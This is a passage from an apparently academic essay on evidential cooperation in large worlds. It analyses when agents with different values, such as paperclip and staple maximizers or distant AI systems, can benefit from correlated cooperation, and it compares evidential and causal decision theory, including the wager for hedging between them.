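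Buhler also suggests that the gains might still be fairly large if only a tiny minority of correlated agents had different values, provided the total number of correlated agents was enormous. The large-group condition counts against this if the minority is tiny for both sides, because a larger population doesn't make up for a low ratio.

*Anthropic decision theory* (2011) describes a similar separation between groups, using hypothetical brands that make everyone who bears them cooperate with one another. Bearers of brand X need not cooperate with bearers of brand Y, even if the brands are otherwise identical. If all these agents had a common ancestor, it would want them to take every available brand, but clippers and staplers who arose separately have no such ancestor.

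### Close copies and strangers

Oesterheld considers the worry that an agent is correlated only with very close copies of itself. Such copies would mostly share the agent's values, so there would be nobody to trade with. Oesterheld is sceptical because a very large range of minds can follow the same decision theory. Two agents can both follow EDT and still want different things and estimate probabilities differently.

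This reply makes it plausible that agents with different values can follow the same decision theory, but it doesn't show how strongly their choices are correlated. If followers of EDT estimate probabilities in very different ways, they may meet Buhler's first condition but fail the second. Oesterheld acknowledges that definite conclusions are hard to draw without an agreed formal theory of how agents should learn and decide.

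The comparison between a woman's earlier self and a stranger doesn't settle the matter either. It shows that an agent has more influence on a close copy than on a stranger, but the condition for a deal depends on the agent's average influence on everyone who shares its values, and many of them may be strangers. For example, paperclip maximizers could arise in many unrelated civilisations, and Alice might have no more influence on most of them than on staplers.

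Suppose Alice has an influence of 0.5 on each close copy and 0.01 on every other agent, whatever it values. Bob is in the same position. The ratio then depends on how many of the agents who share their values are close copies:

| Close copies among agents with the same values | Average influence on own side | Ratio | G has to exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.67 | 2.2 |
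| 3% | 0.025 | 0.40 | 6.1 |
| 10% | 0.059 | 0.17 | 35 |
| All | 0.5 | 0.02 | 2,500 |

With a G of 6, the clippers and staplers can trade if close copies make up slightly less than 3% of each group. So agents with simple values, which many kinds of minds could arrive at independently, can trade more easily than agents whose exact values few agents other than close copies would share. A person with a complicated mix of moral views may be closer to the bottom row.

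However, agents with a shared origin can still have different values, as people on Earth do despite their common evolutionary history. If Buhler is right about origins, the best trading partners may be distant agents who resemble humans and disagree with one another much as humans do. That would suit CLR's proposal to cover only values that people on Earth hold, though Buhler doubts that anyone could work out how common each of these values is among the agents they are correlated with. Even the correlated agents who want something different would not be a random sample of all the agents willing to cooperate.

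Finnveden expects the ratio to be below 1, but the argument for adopting Finnveden's rule for finding deals applies to agents with any values. If Alice decides whether to join by asking whether to adopt that rule, her answer depends little on her being a clipper, so her choice may be nearly as good evidence about staplers as about clippers. This is a good reason not to treat the ratio as negligible. The reason is less convincing for agents who never consider the rule in such general terms, and agents with a common origin are probably more likely to arrive at the same version of the rule.

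### People and distant AI systems

Finnveden also considers trade between AI systems and people who live before artificial general intelligence. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden relies on the principle that people should benefit the values of those whose decisions might correlate with theirs, which could include AI systems elsewhere in the universe. Someone who follows EDT might think that many AI systems do too but that very few people do, and so expect to have more influence on the average AI system than on the average person. Suppose 10% of people and 80% of AI systems follow EDT, and an agent has influence only on those who do. If the influence between a person and an AI system is half as strong as the influence within each group, a person's ratio is 4, but an AI system's ratio is 1/16 because most people don't follow EDT. The product is one quarter, the same as for the clippers and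 staplers, so G again has to be above 4. If there were as many AI systems as people, with equal leverage, each AI system that took part would have to give up only about an eighth as much as each person who did, because eight times as many AI systems would take part. DiGiovanni's doubts apply to this trade too, and could make the product much smaller than one quarter.

### Could the correlation be negative?

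If cooperating made agents with different values less likely to cooperate, Alice would lose paperclips by cooperating and lose more because those agents cooperated less. The large-group condition applies only if both cross-group influences are positive. If both were negative, their product would still be positive, so the condition would be misleading.

Oesterheld thinks negative correlations are unlikely to be common. If you believed that about 0.1% of the evolved agents who have considered ECL decide to cooperate, and then learned that a randomly chosen one of them had done so, you would naturally raise your estimate slightly. If that agent were negatively correlated with the rest, you should lower it instead. A few eccentric agents might reason as you do and then do the opposite, but Oesterheld sees no reason why evolution would produce many of them.

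Oesterheld gives several reasons why an agent wouldn't gain by deliberately becoming negatively correlated with others, so that it defects when they cooperate. To do the opposite of what others do, the agent would apparently have to find out what they are doing. It would also have to cooperate whenever they defected, since an agent that defects unconditionally isn't correlated with anyone. Nor would the change bring any advantage. An agent with no influence on others can simply defect, while an agent with positive influence should expect others to make the same change, and those others would then defect more often.

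Negative correlation also has a mathematical limit. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing. So three agents can't all be perfectly negatively correlated with one another, though they can all be perfectly positively correlated.

To extend this to *n* agents, count cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. The variance of the total number of cooperators is the sum of the agents' own variances and the covariances between them, and it can't be negative. No agent's own variance is more than 1/4, so the average covariance between two different agents is at least

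−1 / (4(*n* − 1)).

For a million agents, the lowest possible value is about −0.00000025, while the highest is 0.25. This means that if every agent is equally likely to cooperate, the average agent's cooperation can be evidence for at most one fewer cooperator among the others, but for up to *n* − 1 more. Oesterheld tentatively suggests that an agent unsure whether its correlations are positive or negative should act as if they are positive, because its influence would be very small if they were negative.

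But this limit is an average over all pairs of agents, so it doesn't guarantee that a trade between two groups will work. Suppose every clipper does what the other clippers do, every stapler does what the other staplers do, and the two groups always do the opposite of each other. If the groups are equal in size, the positive and negative covariances almost cancel and the average is exactly at Oesterheld's limit, even though this would be the worst possible situation for Alice.

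Negative correlation is less of a problem when there are more value systems. If the rates of cooperation in *m* groups all vary by the same amount, the average correlation between two groups is at least −1/(*m* − 1). This limit is −1 for two groups, −0.1 for 11 and −0.01 for 101. A particular pair can still have a strong negative correlation, so the limit is more reassuring for an agent who helps many value systems than for one with a single trading partner.

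Treutlein mentions that a negative correlation might arise if cooperators regard agents outside their group as irrational, and so take their own decision to cooperate as evidence that those agents will defect. Treutlein's model leaves this out by treating the outsiders' choices as independent.

### Where do the estimates come from?

The influences of 0.1 and 0.2 in Finnveden's example are illustrations rather than measurements.

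Nobody could check such numbers directly. If Alice joins, she never finds out how many staplers joined too. Even if she did, she wouldn't learn how many would have joined if she had declined, and her influence is the difference between those two numbers.

People can judge, to some extent, how decisions are related. In Oesterheld's example, Anna hurts her right arm, bandages it with her left, and calls a doctor. When Bob later hurts his left arm, we expect him to bandage that arm rather than copy Anna's movements and bandage his right one. We understand why Anna acted as she did, so we can tell what someone with a similar reason would do in a different position. However, we learned to do this by watching people, and we have not observed any distant civilisations.

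One view is that the influences are purely subjective. Treutlein treats the probabilities in the model as the agents' beliefs about one another, and assumes that agents have the same beliefs about what others will do given their types. Treutlein calls this assumption "too restrictive" unless something such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation brings the beliefs together. Oesterheld compares estimating correlations with Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the principle behind an action. There may be no single correct way to state that principle, but Oesterheld thinks there probably is a correct way to estimate correlations. It would follow from a correct theory of learning and decision-making, even if it depended on the probabilities an agent starts with. Buhler also assumes that there is a fact about whether two decisions are correlated, but expects the same conclusions without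 that assumption.

This disagreement affects whether agents can make a deal. If correct estimates exist, agents who think for long enough might converge on them. Otherwise, two agents could both reason without error and still reach different estimates. Alice might put her ratio at 0.5 and Bob his at 0.1, and neither would ever see evidence that the other was right. A deal would then require G to be above 20, so they couldn't make one with a G of 6.

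A second difficulty is that the estimates depend on one another. Alice has to predict agents who are trying to predict her, so, according to Treutlein, she can't settle her beliefs before she starts choosing. In a comment that Treutlein quotes, Max Daniel connects this problem to his doubts about whether ECL has practical implications for humans.

Buhler describes two ways the same person might decide whether to cooperate, depending on the day. On an ambitious day, Buhler would start by assuming that two agents' decisions are unconnected, look for reasons to think otherwise, estimate the probability of a connection, and calculate whether to cooperate. On another day, Buhler would start with the same assumption, decide that looking for reasons to doubt it isn't worth the time, and defect. So Buhler's decisions on one day may not even be correlated with Buhler's decisions on another.

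The example also shows how a low estimate can sustain itself. If nearly all agents take the shortcut, they defect for the same reason, so their decisions are closely connected. But none of them notices the connection, because that would require the longer calculation. An agent who does the longer calculation learns mainly about others who do it, and may reasonably expect them to be few.

Treutlein still thinks it is prudent for people to form beliefs about distant agents without solving this problem first. A simple principle for dividing gains, such as the Nash bargaining solution, might help them form those beliefs.

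### How knowledge removes influence

Alice's influence comes from her uncertainty about what others will do, so she can lose that influence by learning more about them. Oesterheld summarises this as "lack of knowledge is evidential power". In Oesterheld's letter game, when the postal worker told a player what nearly all the others would choose, the player's own choice stopped being useful evidence of theirs. Even if all the players had been told that everyone else would cooperate, each would still have done better to defect.

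Nobody can tell Alice what distant agents have done, but she could learn a lot about them by reasoning. She might study how intelligence evolves, or run simulations of other civilisations. How this affects a trade depends on what she learns.

We can divide her uncertainty into two parts. Alice doesn't know how readily reasoners in general accept the argument for joining, and she doesn't know how much more or less readily clippers accept it than others do. Suppose the share of clippers who join is the sum of these two unknown amounts, and the share of staplers is the sum of the same general amount and one peculiar to staplers. Let V be the variance of the general amount and W the variance of each group's peculiar amount, and suppose the three amounts are independent. The influence ratio for large groups is then

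*r* = V / (V + W).

If V and W are equal, the ratio is one half. If research then halves V, because agents learn more about how reasoners in general behave, the ratio falls to one third and the clippers and staplers can no longer trade. If the research instead halves W, because agents learn more about what is specific to each group, the ratio rises to two thirds and G only has to be above 2.25. If they learned everything, both variances would be zero, and Alice would only lose a paperclip by joining.

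So better knowledge can help or harm a trade. Agents that can very accurately predict reasoners in general have little to gain from this kind of cooperation, unless they commit before making the prediction. Oesterheld notes that a player who commits to cooperating before the postal worker speaks has reason to expect better news, because correlated players have probably made the same commitment.

A commenter on *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* contrasts this with acausal trade, in which agents who can't interact predict or simulate one another and help only those they expect to help in return. Learning a lot about a partner is useful in acausal trade but seems harmful in ECL. The commenter suspects that agents learn different kinds of things in the two cases. For example, Alice would have a reason to help if she knew that Bob will help only if she does, but would lose a reason if she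 knew that he will help whatever she does.

### Is it worth looking for evidence about correlations?

Agents might also try to find out how strongly they are correlated before deciding. Finnveden's post *Asymmetric ECL with evidence* extends the condition for a deal to cover this possibility. The original game, in which Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $3, is enough to show why such evidence can be a problem.

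Suppose both think there is a 50% chance that they reason exactly alike and a 50% chance that their decisions about paying are unconnected. Each then has an influence of 0.5 and expects to gain $0.50 by paying. Now suppose they can find out, at no cost, which is true.

If Alice looks, she can choose to pay only when she and Bob reason alike. She still gets the full benefit and saves $1 half the time, so looking is worth an extra $0.50 to her on average. Bob can reason the same way. But if both look, they each gain $2 only half the time, or $1 on average, whereas they each gain $2 for certain if both pay without looking.

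Looking for evidence is therefore also a prisoner's dilemma. Each of them does better by looking, whatever the other does in the unconnected case, but both do worse if they both look than if neither does. The solution is also the same, because their decisions about whether to look might be connected even if their decisions about paying are not. They decide whether to look earlier and with the same information. Alice should refuse to look if her refusing raises the probability that Bob refuses in the unconnected case by more than one third in absolute terms.

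Large groups face the same problem. Suppose each clipper has an influence of 0.2 on other clippers and, with equal probability, either 0.2 or 0 on staplers, and that the staplers are in the same position. With a million agents on each side and *k* at 2.4, Alice expects a net gain of 40,000 paperclips if she joins without checking whether the groups are connected, and 140,000 if she checks first and joins only if they are. But if everyone joined without checking, there would be 1.4 million more paperclips, compared with an average of only 700,000 more if everyone checked first.

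An agent who updates on everything it learns can avoid this only by not looking at evidence about correlations. An updateless agent can look and still cooperate, if cooperating in both cases is the policy it would have chosen beforehand. The evidence is then harmless, but the agent can't use it to correct its original estimate of how strongly such policies are correlated.

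## Does the argument need evidential decision theory?

When Alice joins a deal with the staplers, the paperclips she hopes to gain would come from agents she can't affect. She counts them as a reason to join because she follows evidential decision theory (EDT), but most specialists probably prefer causal decision theory (CDT).

### The causal objection

Suppose *m* other clippers and *s* staplers join at *k* = 2.4. This produces 2.4*s* − *m* more paperclips than if nobody had joined. If Alice also joins, there is one fewer paperclip. This is true for every *m* and *s*, so declining dominates joining however many copies she has. A larger universe makes *m* and *s* larger, and a stronger correlation changes which values are likely, but neither affects this result.

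Suppose Alice has a friend who also wants paperclips and can see what every distant agent does. Whatever the friend saw, she would advise Alice to decline. Alice already knows this, so it seems perverse for her to join just because she can't hear the advice.

A causal theorist can agree that joining would give Alice good news about the staplers. But the staplers would have made the same paperclips without her, so joining would leave her one paperclip worse off.

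### The evidentialist's answer

Dominance arguments can go wrong. A student might reason that, whether she passes or fails her exam, she would rather not have spent the week studying, so she shouldn't study. Causal and evidential decision theory both reject this reasoning, because studying makes her more likely to pass. They disagree about cases where an act is evidence for an outcome but doesn't cause it. The evidentialist sees no reason to hold *m* and *s* fixed when Alice expects 100,000 more staplers to join if she joins.

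Evidentialists can also point out that they do better in the cap game against exact copies, where they get $3 each while causal theorists get $1. The causal theorist replies that each evidentialist would have got $4 by defecting, since the copy would have cooperated anyway. Oesterheld, quoting the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, concludes that no experiment can settle the dispute. Both theories correctly predict the result of the action an agent takes. They differ only on what the other action would have led to.

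Cooperating with copies can still have measurable benefits. Oesterheld imagines a planet where near-copies regularly play such games together and agents multiply in proportion to their payoffs. With the payoffs of the cap game, a line of cooperators would grow three times as much per generation as a line of defectors. A causal decision theorist can accept that it is better to be born a cooperator there and still think that each cooperator makes a mistake by cooperating.

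People's choices show some sign of evidential reasoning. In experiments by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992), 97% of players defected when they knew the other player had defected, and 84% did when they knew the other had cooperated. Only 63% defected when they didn't know. Evidential reasoning can explain this lower rate, which causal reasoning can't, because a player's own move is evidence about the other's only when the other's is unknown. However, the usual explanation is that the players were irrational.

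### Gum and genes

Critics of EDT often use medical cases, in which acting on evidence seems plainly wrong. Oesterheld discusses one of Yudkowsky's. People who chew gum die of throat abscesses much more often than people who don't. Researchers then find that a gene causes both the abscesses and a tendency to chew gum, and that chewing actually protects people:

| | With the gene | Without the gene |
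|---|---|---|
| **Chews gum** | 89% die | 8% die |
| **Doesn't chew gum** | 99% die | 11% die |

If 90% of chewers and 10% of non-chewers have the gene, then 81% of chewers and 20% of non-chewers die of abscesses. Someone who treats her chewing as evidence of the gene would give up gum, even though quitting raises her risk of dying and can't change her genes. The critic thinks Alice makes the same mistake when she gives up a paperclip because doing so is evidence about staplers.

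Oesterheld replies that even under EDT, people may have good reason to chew. The gene plausibly works by making people want gum, and the people in the study probably didn't know that chewing protected them. Someone who applies EDT to the table is choosing for a different reason, so her choice is little evidence about her genes. Similarly, wet grass is no evidence of rain if you already know that a sprinkler was on. If she feels a craving, she has that evidence before she decides, so chewing gives her no further evidence about the gene. It also lowers her risk whether or not she has the gene.

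Oesterheld also argues that the two correlations have different sources. The gene causes both the choice and the illness, while Alice's choice is evidence about the staplers' choices because they may reason as she does. A decision theory can therefore ignore correlations that come from genes but count those that come from shared reasoning.

This distinction is clear for exact copies but less so for Alice and Bob, whose influence on each other is only 0.1. Part of that influence might come from something like a gene, such as a taste for fair exchange that evolution might have given many species. Alice can notice this taste in herself before she decides, just as a chewer can notice a craving, so she shouldn't count that part of the correlation. Leaving it out could lower both sides' influence ratios so far that the clippers and staplers can't make a deal.

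### Other theories that support cooperation

An agent can reject EDT and still have reason to cooperate. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and a version of CDT developed by Spohn both support chewing gum and cooperating with a copy:

| Theory | Chew gum? | Cooperate with a copy? |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard CDT** | Yes | No |
| **EDT, if chewing is evidence of the gene** | No | Yes |
| **EDT, if the craving is already known** | Yes | Yes |
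| **Timeless decision theory** | Yes | Yes |
| **Spohn's version of CDT** | Yes | Yes |

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a more recent alternative. An agent that follows FDT considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a particular answer everywhere that procedure runs. If Alice and her copy run the same procedure, they should both cooperate.

FDT is harder to apply to agents who are merely similar. Two fully specified procedures either give the same answer in a given case or they don't, so it isn't obvious what an influence of 0.1 would mean. It could represent Alice's uncertainty about which procedure the staplers use, but there is no agreed way to calculate it. Alice also needs a procedure, such as Finnveden's rule for finding a deal, that she can share with agents who want something else. If she shares her procedure only with other clippers, FDT gives her no reason to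 trade with staplers.

### Committing before the copies exist

Even on standard CDT, an agent can have reason to cooperate with its copies if it can act before they exist. In one of Oesterheld's examples, you learn that you will play the letter game tomorrow for a thousand times the usual stakes. Tonight, a flawless predictor will make nineteen exact copies of you to be the other players. You care only about your own money. If you do nothing, you and the copies will all defect tomorrow and get $5,000 each. But if you can bind yourself today to cooperate, the copies will inherit the commitment, and you will each get $38,000.

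A causal theorist would therefore commit in advance to cooperate in all such cases, but the commitment wouldn't cover the staplers. They aren't copies of a future version of Alice, so nothing she does to herself can change what they do.

Oesterheld notes one exception under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe keeps splitting into branches that may each contain a near-copy of the agent. A commitment today would causally affect a great many of these later agents. But they start with the agent's own values, so there is little to trade unless their values later diverge. This gives causal decision theorists a much narrower argument than the one for cooperation across a large universe.

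### The evidentialist's wager

Someone who favors causal decision theory but isn't certain of it may have another reason to cooperate. MacAskill and colleagues argue for this using a version of Newcomb's problem they call Moral Newcomb. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a predictor expected you to take only box B, and none if she expected you to take both. She is right 99% of the time.

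Under causal decision theory, you should take both boxes, because that saves one more life whatever is in box B. Under evidential decision theory, you should take only box B, because you can then expect to save 9.9 lives instead of 1.1.

**Experts disagree enough that it would be hard to justify giving EDT no chance at all.** In a survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014, about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem, as CDT recommends, and about 20% favoured taking one, as EDT recommends. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour both.

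If you care about lives everywhere, a large universe raises the stakes under evidential decision theory, because each agent whose choice is correlated with yours adds to the expected value of taking one box. Under causal decision theory, the difference between your options is still one life.

An agent that is unsure which decision theory is right should hedge by choosing the option that is best on the theory with much higher stakes, as long as that theory isn't much less likely to be right than the alternative.

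MacAskill and colleagues calculate how many correlated agents it takes for the stakes on evidential decision theory (EDT) to match those on causal decision theory (CDT) when you are 99% confident in CDT. Without correlated agents, the stakes are 8.8 lives on EDT and one life on CDT. Weighting each figure by your confidence in the theory gives 0.088 and 0.99, so the stakes on EDT have to be 11.25 times as high. If your choice makes each of the other agents only 1 percentage point more likely to choose the same way, 1,025 other agents are enough.

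### The wager in paperclips

The simplest way to hedge is to weight each theory's expected value by how likely that theory is to be right. Let *P* be the probability Alice gives to EDT, with the rest going to CDT. With a million agents on each side and *k* = 2.4, joining changes her expected number of paperclips by about

*P* × 40,000 − (1 − *P*) × 1.

This is positive if *P* is more than about 1 in 40,000. Bob gives up 2.4 staples himself and expects to gain about 120,000 on EDT, so he needs a probability of only about 1 in 50,000. For Alice, the figure depends on the size of the groups:

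| Agents on each side | Alice's expected gain on EDT | Probability of EDT she needs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 39 | 2.5% |
| 1 million | 40,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 1 billion | 40 million | 1 in 40 million |

The calculation assumes Alice has the same influence when she joins because of the wager. But if she mostly believes CDT and joins only as a hedge, her choice is evidence mainly about others who hedge. If this made all her influences a hundred times weaker, her expected gain would be about 400 paperclips, and she would need a probability of about 1 in 400.

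Under the wager, a larger population strengthens the case for joining only if the trade is already good for Alice on EDT. If *k* is 1.9, she expects to lose about 10,000 paperclips on EDT and one on CDT, so she should decline however she divides her confidence between the two theories.

### Should agents hedge?

MacAskill and colleagues support hedging between decision theories with cases where ignoring one theory seems reckless. In one case, taking both boxes gains you a stick of gum according to CDT but gives up a million doses of a cure according to EDT. Most people would take one box even if they thought CDT more likely to be right. If the stakes are reversed, taking both boxes seems better. MacAskill and colleagues also ran a study in which people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake according to EDT.

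In another case, you can pay $5 for a book from the future that proves which decision theory is correct. You will forget the book after deciding, so it can only help with this choice. Buying it before a decision about saving lives seems sensible. But an agent certain of either theory would see the $5 as a waste, so the purchase makes sense only if uncertainty between theories can affect what you should do.

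Instead of hedging, an agent could act on whichever decision theory it finds most likely. An agent 51% confident in CDT would then always decline, however high the stakes are according to EDT. MacAskill and colleagues admit that they can't rule out this approach, and that uncertainty about how to hedge seems to require a further theory, then another, without end. They leave open whether agents ought to hedge at all, and argue only that those who should hedge should generally follow EDT.

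### Comparing value across theories

Hedging between CDT and EDT requires a common scale for the two theories. Finding one is a serious problem in ethics, where it is unclear how to weigh a broken promise on one moral theory against a lost life on another. MacAskill and colleagues think it is much easier here, because CDT and EDT disagree only about which probabilities to use. An outcome, such as an extra paperclip, can be worth the same on both. For each outcome O of an act A, EDT uses the probability of O given that the agent does A, while CDT uses the probability that O would happen if the agent did A.

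MacAskill and colleagues show that this scale does not automatically favour EDT by giving a case in which it favours CDT. You face two boxes of money for charity. On CDT you should take both, because that adds $10,000, and on EDT you should take only one, which is worth $9,600 more. You also have an evil twin who always chooses as you do, faces boxes with half as much money, and gives to a cause that exactly cancels out your charity. The twin reduces the stakes on EDT to $4,800 but leaves those on CDT at $10,000.

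They expect such cancellation to be rare when there are many correlated agents. In a trade between groups, however, the trade itself produces it. Alice's decision to join is evidence that staplers will make 240,000 more paperclips and clippers 200,000 fewer, so the loss cancels five sixths of the gain. At *k* = 2, the gain and loss would cancel almost exactly. The wager therefore needs much better estimates of influence in her case than in Moral Newcomb, where every correlated agent who takes one box adds to the good she can expect.

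MacAskill and colleagues also consider agents who tend to do the opposite of what you do. They argue that even if you doubt that most correlations are positive, it would be a striking coincidence if the positive and negative ones cancelled exactly, so the stakes would still be higher on EDT. But an agent can know that they don't cancel without knowing which kind outweighs the other. If a net positive and a net negative correlation seem equally likely and equally large, the agent's choice still has no expected evidential value.

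### Very small probabilities

As the table shows, the probability Alice needs falls towards zero as the population grows. With a billion agents on each side, she should join even if she is 99.9999% confident in CDT. Many people would see this as a reason to distrust the method. An agent who uses it could also have to follow another theory that is almost certainly wrong, if the stakes under that theory were high enough.

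Alice can avoid this problem if she takes EDT seriously. If she gives it a probability of 20%, she needs an expected gain of only 4 paperclips, so slightly more than 120 agents on each side would be enough. She could then ignore every theory she thought less than 1% likely and still join. The objection is much stronger against someone who finds EDT almost absurd and joins only because the universe is so large.

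In an infinite universe, any confidence in EDT above zero, however small, may be enough. One proposal for comparing acts in infinite worlds is to calculate each act's expected value within larger and larger regions around the agent, and to rank one act above another if its expected value stays higher beyond some size. The stakes on EDT keep growing with the region while those on CDT don't, so EDT eventually determines the ranking. But MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that under this proposal the ranking can change if people move around without becoming better or worse off. They conclude that the wager probably works on any view that doesn't make most infinite worlds incomparable.

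### When the probabilities are vague

Alice may not be able to give a single number for her influence on distant agents. Suppose she can say only that her influence on each stapler is between 0.05 and 0.15, while her influence on other clippers is 0.2. At *k* = 2.4, her expected change under EDT then ranges from a loss of 80,000 paperclips to a gain of 160,000.

If she gives EDT a probability of 1%, the combined figure runs from a loss of about 800 to a gain of about 1,600. The single paperclip that would have decided the matter under CDT is now negligible. So an agent that had a clear reason to decline can be left with no clear answer once it accepts the wager. She would still decline if she judged each act by its worst estimate. She has a clear reason to join only if her whole range is above about 0.083.

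This uncertainty affects her whether or not she joins, because if distant agents' choices matter on EDT, her declining is also evidence about those choices. Considering only her causal effects would be easier, but it would mean ignoring other possible effects merely because they are hard to estimate.

### What else can an agent wager on?

*Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality* (Treutlein 2018) outlines three wagers for the view that this kind of cooperation should affect what people do. A wager here is a reason to act as if something is true because the choice matters much more if it is. Oesterheld makes such arguments about the size of the universe and about whether correlations are mostly positive. Oesterheld also credits Treutlein with an earlier version of the argument about decision theory, which says that EDT and other non-causal theories immediately dominate the calculation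 in a sufficiently large universe.

A wager on decision theory can be combined with a wager on the size of the universe. If Alice gives EDT a 1% chance and independently gives a 1% chance to a universe with a million agents on each side, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that joining is worth 40,000 paperclips to her, which averages out to 4 paperclips. She loses one paperclip in nearly all other cases, so joining is still better by about 3 paperclips on average.

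She can also wager that her choice is evidence about other agents' choices. If it isn't, she again loses only her own paperclip, because no other clipper's decision depends on hers in any way.

But she risks a large loss if she bets that her influence reaches agents with different values. Suppose she is sure of EDT and of her 0.2 influence on other clippers, but thinks her influence on staplers might be either 0.1 or zero. If it is 0.1, joining gains her 40,000 paperclips. If it is zero, joining is evidence that 200,000 other clippers are each giving up a paperclip for nothing. She should join only if she is more than five sixths confident that it is 0.1, and a larger universe wouldn't lower that threshold.
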